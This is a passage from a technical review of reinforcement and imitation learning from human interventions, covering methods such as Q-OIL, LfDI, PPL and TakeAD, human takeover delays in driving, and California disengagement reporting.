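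The task critic also draws its next action from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Q-OIL therefore gives the agent little reason to seek or avoid the supervisor, but it learns only from the task reward that drifting is bad. The separation is imperfect because raising a neural network's value for one step also raises its values for similar steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues see this as useful for exploration, but the last moments of a mistake resemble the first moments of its correction, so some of the bonus may reach the mistake.

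In three simulated manipulation tasks with a simulated supervisor, Q-OIL learned faster and succeeded more often than the other methods tested, including HG-DAgger, Sirius, PVP and RLIF. Four people then supervised six methods on two of the tasks, and Q-OIL again did best and needed fewer interventions. On a real robot arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the arm, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

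The team also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. The baseline was Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections.

| Task | Success, baseline | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, baseline | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket (30 attempts) | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
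| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube (10 attempts) | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result is convincing for the policies tested, but the difference in the coffee task is only four attempts. The researchers expect the bonus to fade as interventions become rarer, so that the task reward alone determines what the agent finally learns. But in these runs the human still controlled a tenth to a fifth of the steps, so the bonus probably influenced the final policies.

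Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the corrections are. In simulation, when the supervisor's policy always succeeded, most methods reached a high success rate quickly and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, whose policies succeeded about half the time.

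## When and how people really intervene

Many of the supervisors in the experiments so far were programs that reacted at once, or after a fixed delay, and judged every action by the same rule. People notice mistakes late, need time to act, and sometimes step in when nothing is wrong.

### Which steps a late takeover should count against

In the 100-step example, steps 40 to 47 are faulty and the takeover comes at step 48. An algorithm that treats every uninterrupted step as acceptable accepts all eight faulty steps. If it marks the last 0.5 seconds before the takeover as bad, it catches steps 43 to 47 but misses the first three. With the 1.5-second window of EIL and Sirius, it catches all eight but also marks seven good steps as bad. The right window here is 0.8 seconds, but the log doesn't contain that number, and the delay varies between takeovers.

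Delay also makes corrections less useful, because a late one shows how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* by training HG-DAgger on three equally large data sets for a simulated humanoid robot. The average reward was 4,165 when the simulated supervisor reacted quickly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one.

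### How long drivers take

The best measurements of human delay come from research on cars that ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. A meta-analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most distributions have a long tail of slow reactions, so some drivers need much longer than the average.

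Drivers take longer to take over in heavier traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers also take longer when the situation is less urgent. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each extra second before a possible collision adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. Secondary tasks that occupy the eyes also increase takeover time, but listening tasks do not. Findings on the effect of age are inconsistent.

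These studies measure the times from an alarm. A supervisor who trains an agent usually gets no alarm and has to notice the mistake first, but is already watching and may have their hands on the controls, so the delay could be shorter or longer than in these studies. The table shows what happens to fixed windows if the drift in the example begins 2.7 seconds before the takeover, at step 21, instead of 0.8 seconds before it.

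| Steps marked as bad | Drift begins 0.8 s before the takeover | Drift begins 2.7 s before the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| none | misses 8 faulty steps | misses 27 faulty steps |
| last 0.5 s | misses 3 faulty steps | misses 22 faulty steps |
| last 1.5 s | condemns 7 good steps | misses 12 faulty steps |
| last 3 s | condemns 22 good steps | condemns 3 good steps |

The moment of takeover is easier to determine. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. Among the analyzed takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the system recorded switching off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, less than one step in the example.

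However, the danger often peaks after the takeover. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. The first dozen steps of a good correction can therefore be the most dangerous of the whole run, which supports labeling the start of a correction as bad, as EIL allows.

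### Remedies for a late reaction

EIL and Sirius each use a fixed-length look-back window for every takeover. Zhu and colleagues tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps in a simulated highway. It performed poorly when they marked all 30 steps as bad, and also when they counted every step outside the shorter window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps contained both good and bad driving, so they counted only the steps outside the longer window as good.

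Another option is to leave out the doubtful steps. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a network to recognize a sandwich-making robot's mistakes. They marked the last 1.5 seconds before each takeover as bad and ignored the stretch from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it. When they added these labels to hand-made ones, the network flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, at the same false-alarm rate. The takeovers also defined what counted as a mistake, so these percentages measure agreement with the operators. In the 100-step example, this rule would mark steps 33 to 39 as bad and discard the 32 steps before them.

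RLIF and HACO avoid choosing a window by penalizing a single step, just before the takeover in RLIF and at its start in HACO. Temporal-difference learning then has to carry the penalty back to the mistake. This gets harder as the delay grows, and RLIF failed in the lander simulation when stops came late. HACO reduces the penalty when the agent's action is similar to the human's, so an agent that is already recovering is barely penalized, but this also leaves almost no penalty to carry back to the mistake.

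COACH, an algorithm that learns from a trainer's positive and negative feedback, accounts for the delay by crediting each piece of feedback to what the agent did d steps earlier. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) puts the typical human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. At ten steps a second, this shift would assign the takeover at step 48 to a step between 40 and 46, inside the drift. COACH's weakness is that d is fixed. The original experiments used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a little over one second and notes that the right value depends on the trainer and the task. Among drivers, the delay varies by more than the difference between these two values, even for the same task.

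Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor instead. After each intervention, the supervisor rates from 1 to 4 how far things had gone:

1. a minor mistake;
2. a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps;
3. a critical state in which only immediate action can help;
4. a crash that has already happened or that the supervisor could not prevent.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the supervisor steps in when the total cost of the agent's recent steps exceeds a tolerance, which the rating approximates. A stretch that led to an intervention at rating 3 must then have cost more than a stretch that the supervisor let pass at a tolerance of 3 or less. The method trains a cost for each state and action on many such pairs:

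P(stretch i costs more than stretch j) = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

Here Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the sums of the learned costs over each stretch. If they are 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Because this loss constrains only the totals, training can assign high costs to the steps that repeatedly appear before interventions and low costs to the harmless steps around them. A second loss uses the supervisor's actions with random noise added, and trains the network to assign higher costs to larger deviations. The agent then learns to copy the corrections and to avoid high costs everywhere.

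Human experts supervised the agents in three simulated traffic scenes. The table shows the share of test runs that ended with the car crashed, off the road, or on the wrong side of it.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The advantage is large only on the highway, where the researchers had collected over 2,200 interventions. It also depends on the ratings, since the highway figure rose from 0.34 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced them with the rough tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for. Still, of these remedies, only rating each takeover measures the delay case by case, and the supervisor can do it after the session.

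### Stalled progress and clumsy corrections

Zhu and colleagues noticed that their supervisors sometimes saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied such decisions more closely before they designed Q-OIL. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. Across 24 training runs, they controlled the arm for about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and value functions to estimate how good each state and action was.

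Just before people intervened, the robot's action was about as close in quality to the best available action as at other times. The difference was that the value of the state had leveled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The researchers conclude that people react to stalled progress rather than to a single bad action. This conflicts with the simulated supervisors in RLIF and the model of human decisions in MILE, which consider only the current step.

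The researchers turned the finding into a gate for simulated supervisors:

P(intervention) = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

V\* is the value of a state according to the reference, k is the number of steps to look back, and α is the higher of the two probabilities. The best fit to the human data was k = 9 with a threshold of δ = −0.158. Since the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still doesn't cross it. In these tasks a state d steps from success has a value of about 0.99ᵈ, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.34 means the remaining distance has grown from 69 to 107 steps. The fitted gate therefore detects clear setbacks better than it detects stalling.

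The gate predicted human interventions better than a rule based on single actions, but not well. It caught 61% of the interventions, against 45% for the other rule, and 17.5% of its predictions were right, against 11%. It did better at ranking algorithms. Simulated supervisors with this gate ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as the four people who had supervised them on two tasks. Simulated supervisors that acted at random or judged single actions produced different orders, and those that judged single actions favored HG-DAgger. Comparisons that rely on such supervisors, including several in the earlier sections, may therefore not predict which method works best with people.

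Two rankings of six algorithms would match perfectly by chance only once in 720 tries. But the human ranking comes from 48 runs, one for each combination of person, task and algorithm, so it could have changed if a few runs had gone differently. The researchers also tuned k and δ on human data from all tasks and participants, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they used separate data to test the gate's predictions.

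The main finding also partly reflects the study's instructions, because participants were told to step in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. Reaction time could produce the same pattern, because the value has already fallen by the time a person responds to a single bad action.

The evidence on the quality of corrections is stronger. The researchers divided the number of steps remaining to the goal after an action by the number remaining after the best action. This ratio, which is higher for worse actions, averaged 1.91 for full human demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. People steered the arm with a small joystick-like device while watching two camera views,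 and a better interface might have helped.

People also seemed to pursue a different solution from the one the agent eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right. The researchers infer this because the final policy preferred different actions from the ones people took in the same states, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Clumsy human actions could also explain part of the difference. If the inference is right, an agent that copies the corrections has to combine two incompatible ways of doing the task.

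### Danger, impatience or a difference of style

Nothing dangerous could happen in the simulated tasks, so an intervention there mostly meant that the robot was not making progress. On the road, the reasons are more varied. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers for analysis, removing unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. In many of the removed cases, the car may have been driving well until the driver took over.

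The reason for a takeover matters because the same penalty can make an agent safer or more reckless. Suppose an agent slows down before a blind bend and an impatient supervisor takes over to go faster. RLIF penalizes the step before the takeover and EIL marks the braking as bad, so both teach the agent to enter the bend faster. If the agent had been going too fast and the supervisor had braked, the same labels would teach it to slow down. A correction shows whether the supervisor wanted more speed or less, but not whether they intervened out of preference or concern for safety. Even the ratings in LfDI mix the two, because slowing down substantially gets a 2, the same rating as a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps.

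*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, recommends recording the purpose of each correction, since pulling back from danger and showing how to finish a task provide different learning signals. It also warns that fewer interventions may not mean improvement if failures increase. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) similarly separates *safety takeovers*, which operators perform to prevent harm such as rising contact forces, from occasional *coverage interventions*, which show the robot rare situations under controlled conditions. An algorithm that penalized every takeover would also penalize the robot for coverage interventions, which are only meant to teach it.

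### Stricter judgment of capable robots

A supervisor's standard also depends on how good the robot seems. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed colored shapes into holes. Each person watched 64 attempts by either a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of them without help, or an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The researchers also varied how clearly the robot's movement revealed its goal, a property they call *legibility*.

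They expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later, but found the opposite.

| Measure | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a correction, direct movements | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Time until a correction, legible movements | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

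The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. The study treated each person's attempts as independent when comparing times, which makes those differences look more certain than they are.

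The results also affect how to interpret silence. The incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of 64 attempts, and people let 11.3% of those failures pass, or about five. They also let nearly all of its 16 successes pass, so about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and advise trusting silence less when the robot is competent. Those shares don't fit their other figures, which imply that silence is least reliable when the robot is poor, as it usually is early in training.

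If the same person became stricter as an agent improved, a late intervention would indicate a smaller mistake than an early one. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, had already found that people's numerical feedback depends on the agent's current behavior. Zhu and colleagues assume that supervisors instead grow more tolerant as they come to trust the agent. The shape-sorting study can't settle this because each participant saw a robot at only one level of ability, which never improved. An algorithm that gives every intervention the same penalty throughout training doesn't account for either change.

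### Learning from poor corrections

Clumsy corrections are a bigger problem when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls a humanoid robot by moving their body and hands. Even skilled operators hesitate at the start of a takeover, pull their hands back or need time to adapt to the robot's pose. When the researchers trained the robot with HG-DAgger, it copied the hesitation and did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations. Ai and colleagues found corrections far more useful, but their operators held motorized arms that were already in the robot's position. Whether copying corrections helps therefore depends partly on how smoothly a person can take over.

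*ROVE* divides a takeover into an *adaptation phase*, in which the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery phase. The penalty is 1 for each step and 500 for a failed run. A takeover also carries a penalty of 500, applied at the end of the adaptation phase. Suppose the supervisor in the 100-step example fumbles for the first five steps, 48 to 52. RLIF would penalize step 47, so the fumbling would look as harmless as the recovery. *ROVE* would apply the penalty at step 52, so the fumbling would carry the same large penalty as the drift.

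The value estimate then leans toward the better results in the data. Errors get weight τ when the recorded result is better than the current estimate and 1 − τ when it is worse. Suppose similar situations led equally often to totals of −100 and −20. An ordinary estimate would settle at −60, but with τ = 0.9 it settles at −28, close to what a good recovery achieves. The algorithm labels about the best 30% of action sequences as good, judged by how much they improve on this estimate. It trains the policy on all the sequences with their labels and steers it toward the good ones when the robot acts.

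Over three rounds of supervised runs, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster (30 trials per policy). The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. With a version that looked further ahead, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials.

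*ROVE* and Q-OIL can discount a bad correction because they also use information about whether the task succeeded. HG-DAgger and HACO lack this information and are designed to treat the supervisor's action as the better one, even when it moves the robot away from its goal.

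## Which dangerous states interventions cover

No remedy for late or clumsy corrections can help where a supervisor never intervened. Supervisors can only react to what they see the current agent do, so some dangers appear often in the intervention log and others never appear.

### What a supervised log leaves out

In the 100-step example, the supervisor takes the wheel before the car leaves the road. The log therefore has no state in which the car is on the grass, and an agent trained on it never learns how to get back from there. Better supervisors leave more of these *missing states* because they step in earlier. The log also has a *missing outcome*, because nobody knows whether the agent would have recovered by itself at step 50. It does contain 17 steps of careful steering by a person, and over many takeovers such steps can add up to a *surplus of cautious recoveries*, as in HACO's training.

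Intervention data also lacks states the agent hasn't reached yet, as with the Road Runner blocker. As the agent improves, more of the old data describes mistakes it no longer makes. Coverage depends on the supervisor too, who may be very strict in safety-critical states and much less strict elsewhere, as Pronovost and colleagues point out.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured which states were missing from the training data of SimLingo, a driving model that steers from camera images and learned from recordings of an expert. They compared times to collision in that data with those in a simulator where the model drove by itself. Near-collisions were frequent when the model drove but scarce in the training data, and collisions caused about 80% of its failed routes.

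The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the car had followed the advice of a *privileged* expert, a program that reads the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator. The expert proposed a plan for each moment before a crash. In about 30% of these moments, the car would still have been on course for a collision if it had followed the plan. The expert usually responded to a predicted collision by braking along its planned route, which doesn't help if the car can't stop in time. In an ordinary log, all of these plans would have looked like good advice.

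Even large collections of takeovers contain few examples of rare hazards. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the driving issues in the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%.

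*AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that an operator who decides when to hand back control may continue into states the robot already handles, so the useful part becomes a smaller share of the recording. Its system returns control automatically once the robot is back in familiar states, which gave a higher average success rate than manual switching across seven tasks. A recorded takeover may also fail, so *WALL-SS* (2026) does not count one as a successful recovery without separate evidence.

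### Learning about states the car never reached

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai, Peng and Zhou, addresses the missing states. It shows the supervisor where the agent is heading so that they can step in early. Early intervention on its own would make the coverage worse, because the person then corrects the agent in states that are still safe. PPL therefore applies each correction to the predicted states as well:

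1. Every ten steps (one second in the driving task), the agent proposes an action, and a prediction model works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps.
2. The screen shows this path as a row of dots. If it leads to a crash or off the road, the supervisor takes over for the next ten steps.
3. At each step of the takeover, the algorithm stores the state and the supervisor's action as an example to copy.
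4. It also samples the action the agent would have taken and predicts the next L states that this action would lead to. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a *preference pair*, which records that the supervisor's action is better than the agent's.
5. The policy trains on both sets of data while the driving continues.

With L = 4, a one-second takeover produces 10 examples to copy and 50 preference pairs. At step 48 of the 100-step example, the agent may still propose driving toward the edge. The predicted states then lie closer to the edge or beyond it, and steering back is the preferred action in the pairs for those states, even though the car never reached them.

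The loss for the policy π averages two terms, the first over the preference pairs and the second over the examples to copy:

−ln σ(β ln π(a_human | s̃) − β ln π(a_agent | s̃)) − ln π(a_human | s)

Here s̃ is a state from a preference pair, s is a state from the takeover, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The second term is behavioral cloning. The first is called *contrastive* because it depends only on how the two actions compare. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the contrastive term is 0.81 if the policy makes the agent's action ten times as likely as the supervisor's, 0.69 if both are equally likely, and 0.58 if the supervisor's is ten times as likely. The term therefore pushes the policy only gently toward the supervisor's action, which is sensible because the labels are partly guesses.

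The guess is that the supervisor would do the same thing a few steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that shows what this costs. If J is the expected discounted reward of a policy, then for small β

J(human) − J(agent) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

where O hides constant factors. The three quantities are:

- δ_dist, the distance between the states the agent visits when it drives alone and the states in the preference data;
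- δ_pref, the distance between the recorded pairs and the pairs one would get by asking both human and agent in the predicted state itself;
- ε, how much worse the agent's policy fits the recorded pairs than the human's policy does.

A larger L brings in more of the risky states ahead, which lowers δ_dist, but it also applies the supervisor's action further from the state where they chose it, which raises δ_pref. The bound describes this trade-off but can't be used to calculate L. When states and actions vary continuously, both distances, taken literally, are at their maximum, because a finite set of recorded points never matches a continuous distribution.

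The experiments show the same trade-off. In MetaDrive, test success rose as the horizon L increased from 2 to 4, then leveled off and fell. The best horizon was therefore about 0.4 seconds, much shorter than many drivers' delays. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) did after 15,000.

The table compares methods that use a human supervisor in MetaDrive after 10,000 steps. Thrifty-DAgger is an algorithm that determines when to request help.

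| Method | Steps under human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 0.76 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 0.45 |
| IWR | 5,200 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 |
| EIL | 6,900 | 0.01 |

PPL needed 12 minutes for this. The short training favors methods that learn quickly at the start, since HACO reached 0.83 in its original tests with three times as many steps. But PPL also kept its lead when a trained driving policy replaced the human supervisor. For every method, this policy took over whenever the predicted path contained a violation or the car was too slow, so the display can't explain the difference. PPL reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, against 0.56 for PVP after 10,000, and the supervising policy scored only 0.83.

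PPL also did best in two simulated robot tasks from Robosuite, again with trained policies as supervisors. In table wiping, it reached a success rate of 0.80 after 2,000 steps, 200 of them under the supervisor's control, while PVP reached 0.58 after 4,000 steps. In the harder task of placing a ring over a cylinder, PPL reached 0.51 and PVP 0.35 after 200,000 steps, compared with 0.60 for the supervisor.

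In MetaDrive, PPL reached 0.81 with both its cloning and preference losses, 0.42 with cloning alone and 0.04 with the preference loss alone. Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted states, instead of comparing it with the agent's, gave 0.36, no better than leaving out the predicted states. The supervisor's actions are apparently too inaccurate to copy in those states but good enough to rank above the agent's.

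In most of these tests, the predictions came from running the simulator forward, which is impossible on a real road. A simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary did nearly as well (0.78). PPL also still beat the other methods with random errors of up to 25% in the predicted driving states. However, Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows and performs the right correction, and they have not tested PPL on a physical robot.

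### Collecting takeovers where a driving policy fails

PPL covers states around the takeovers that happen to occur. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead choose where takeovers will occur. They start with an *end-to-end* driving policy, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path and steering, throttle and brake commands. The policy was trained by imitation and is tested in the CARLA simulator on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes.

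The researchers first found the scenario types in which the driving score, which combines progress with rule-following, averaged below 60. The policy then drove training routes with these scenarios while PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact data, supervised it in place of a human. The expert took control for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering command differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. The researchers discarded the few takeovers in which the expert itself crashed, got stuck or left the route.

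Each round of training has two stages. The policy first imitates the original demonstrations and all takeovers collected so far, as in DAgger. It then trains on preference pairs from the latest takeovers, in which the expert's action is preferred to the policy's currently most probable action. The pairs change as the policy changes, and the preference loss is zero once the expert's action becomes the most probable.

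| Version | Driving score (0–100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| One round, imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| One round, preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| One round, both stages | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| Four rounds, both stages | 71.4 | 40.8% |
| PDM-Lite (the expert) | 96.3 | 83.5% |

The test routes differed from the training routes, so the gains don't come from memorizing places. According to Liu, Gao and colleagues, imitation alone makes the expert's action more likely but does not push the policy away from its own bad choice. Improvement stopped after the fourth round, which they attribute to the base network's inability to tell red traffic lights from green ones, a problem that more takeovers can't fix.

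The five rounds produced 8,596, 6,106, 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 samples. The count fell after the first round but then stayed near 6,000, even though the policy was improving. A better policy needs fewer takeovers on ordinary routes, so the count probably held steady because the scenarios were chosen to be hard.

TakeAD's recordings begin when the expert takes control, so they mostly show how to recover from danger, not how to avoid it. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds the last second before each takeover. No expert action exists for that second, so the paper pairs it with a verbal instruction. Zhong and colleagues object that states with the same warning, such as "decelerate", can require quite different paths and speeds.

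RoG-DAgger collects data in two separate runs. In one, the agent keeps control until it crashes, leaves its lane or runs a red light or stop sign, and then the expert shows how to recover. This run requires a simulator because the agent is allowed to crash. In the other, the expert takes over when normal emergency braking would no longer prevent a predicted crash but a change of path still could. A single run can't provide both kinds of data, because the earlier takeovers prevent the failures. The expert can also swerve, and the method keeps only plans predicted to avoid the collision. RoG-DAgger raised SimLingo's success rate by 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive, and from 55% to 66% on a benchmark of unfamiliar situations. On Bench2Drive, it did better than TakeAD and about as well as the method in *Learning from Mistakes*.

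Ren and colleagues used 11,162 recordings of takeovers by real drivers, some late and some needless. Each recording covers up to 30 seconds before and after the takeover. For each moment in the last six seconds before a takeover, their method builds a set of possible paths. Some are the driver's own correction moved earlier by half a second or more, and others are variations on the paths the car's software had planned. A second network, trained on normal driving and on the fact that the driver objected, scores all the paths. The method replaces the recorded path only if another scores clearly higher.

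Scoring is necessary because shifting a correction in time can make it unsafe. Making a lane change earlier before a turn works well, but the same shift on a sharply curved ramp can take the car off the road. In simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, the success rate rose from 70.9% for the deployed software to 75.3% with direct imitation of the logs and 81.6% with the selected paths. The advantage over imitation suggests how much late and needless takeovers hurt performance. However, a network estimated the outcomes of the alternative paths, since no car drove them at the time.

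### Turning ten interventions into a thousand

A person who has shown a robot how to recover from one missed grasp has, in a sense, shown it how to recover from similar ones a few centimeters away. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, use this to multiply interventions automatically. Their robot arm is wrong about where an object is, for example by up to 4 cm in each direction, and misses it. After a person has corrected ten such mistakes, the system works by itself:

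1. Place the object in a new position and give the robot a new wrong belief about it.
2. Let the robot's policy run until contact shows that it has made a mistake.
3. Pick one of the ten human recoveries at random, shift and rotate it to fit the object's true position, and replay it.
4. If the task succeeds, add the recovery part to the training data. Otherwise, discard the attempt.

The table gives success rates over 50 simulated trials. Each is the best result from any point in training.

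| Training data added | Fitting a nut on a peg | Two-piece assembly | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 copies with new object positions but the old mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 copies with new positions and new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The last two rows separate the effect of varied scenes from the effect of varied mistakes. Letting the policy make new mistakes nearly doubled success on the coffee machine, which is direct evidence that covering the agent's own errors matters.

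Synthetic interventions were less effective than the same number of human ones. On the assembly task, the success rate was 24% with 100 synthetic interventions and 46% with 100 human ones. But the synthetic data came from only ten human interventions, which took 3.6 minutes, compared with 29.9 minutes for 100. With 5,000 synthetic interventions, the success rate reached 88%. A policy trained this way in simulation also grasped a block in nine of ten trials on a real arm, while the original policy never succeeded.

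The method needs the object's true position while it generates data, and it has been shown only for rigid objects and slow movements. It adds variety within a kind of mistake that the designers already know about. Because it discards failed replays, its data leave out the states from which the borrowed recovery doesn't work, which are probably the worst ones.

Later systems vary in where they get failures and recoveries. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) makes slightly altered copies of each failure state it has observed, runs a recovery program from each copy, and again keeps only the successes. *CARE* (2026) learns how failed runs deviate at each stage of a task and generates new deviations, which a planner corrects in simulation and a person corrects on real robots. *PGDG* (2026) needs no failures because it builds recoveries around a single demonstration and checks them against simulated physics. This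 avoids supervision, but the recoveries are not based on the mistakes a particular agent makes.

*RoboRecover* (2026) found that one policy can often recover from a state that is difficult for another. It therefore looks for simulated states in which its main policy recovers less than 40% of the time and some other policy recovers more than 60% of the time. It uses the other policy's successful recoveries as corrections. States from which no policy recovers produce no examples.

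### Searching for hazards in simulation

Designers can also create dangerous situations deliberately. Ren and colleagues describe several systems that do this for driving. DRARL infers the likely cause of each takeover and generates similar scenarios to train on. CAT alters the traffic in recorded scenes so that other vehicles create hazards. World Engine searches fleet logs for critical situations and generates variations of them, and its developers report improvements in road tests.

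Searching in simulation for variations of a near-miss is the most direct way to address rare hazards, because one near-miss can become thousands. But the search only finds dangers that the simulator can represent, and improvements in a simulator may not carry over to real vehicles. Ren and colleagues also observe that these systems train mainly on simulated rewards or generated demonstrations, not on people's corrections. The takeover helps select which situations to simulate, but the supervisor's judgment doesn't determine what counts as good driving in them, so part of the signal is lost.

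### Why road-test reports are hard to compare

California has the longest-running public record of takeovers. From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads had to report *disengagements*, in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. People have often treated miles per disengagement as a score for the software.

The average number of miles per takeover depends on the routes a car drives. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 miles on freeways. If 90% of its miles are on freeways, it averages about 6,900 miles per takeover. If 90% are in the city, the same car with the same driver averages about 1,100.

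California's rules also excluded miles driven on private roads, in other states, in simulation and in any service under a deployment permit from the reports, according to the DMV press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). When a company starts commercial service in an area it knows well, those miles therefore drop out of its record, and the remaining miles may come from newer and harder areas. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

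Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used average miles per disengagement to criticize Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software would produce this drop, but so would harder routes or more cautious drivers, and the averages alone don't show which caused it. Companies have also counted disengagements differently, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the statistic messy.

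California has since dropped the requirement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the requirement covered any switch out of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, and so gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. They had lobbied for this change, but the DMV's reasoning matches research on takeover logs, which found that many interventions resulted from operating decisions or a driver's caution.

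The new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require reports of hard braking and of vehicles that stop and can't continue. Hard braking depends less on a driver's opinion than a takeover does. But if a safety driver takes over early and slows down gently, there is no hard braking to report, so there will also be fewer of these reports when supervision works well.

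The same selection affects training data. The takeovers that Wang and Zhou analyzed come from the researchers' own drives around Tampa and from volunteers who contributed recordings made with openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Each clip covers ten seconds before and ten seconds after the assistance switched off. An agent trained on such clips would learn from the roads these people happened to drive and from the moments when they lost confidence in the system or wanted to drive themselves.

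## The supervisor's time and attention

Recording an intervention also means that somebody watched all the uneventful steps before it. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time this takes when the aim is to train a blocker:

supervision time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the training set contained 120 attempts. Multiplying these figures gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

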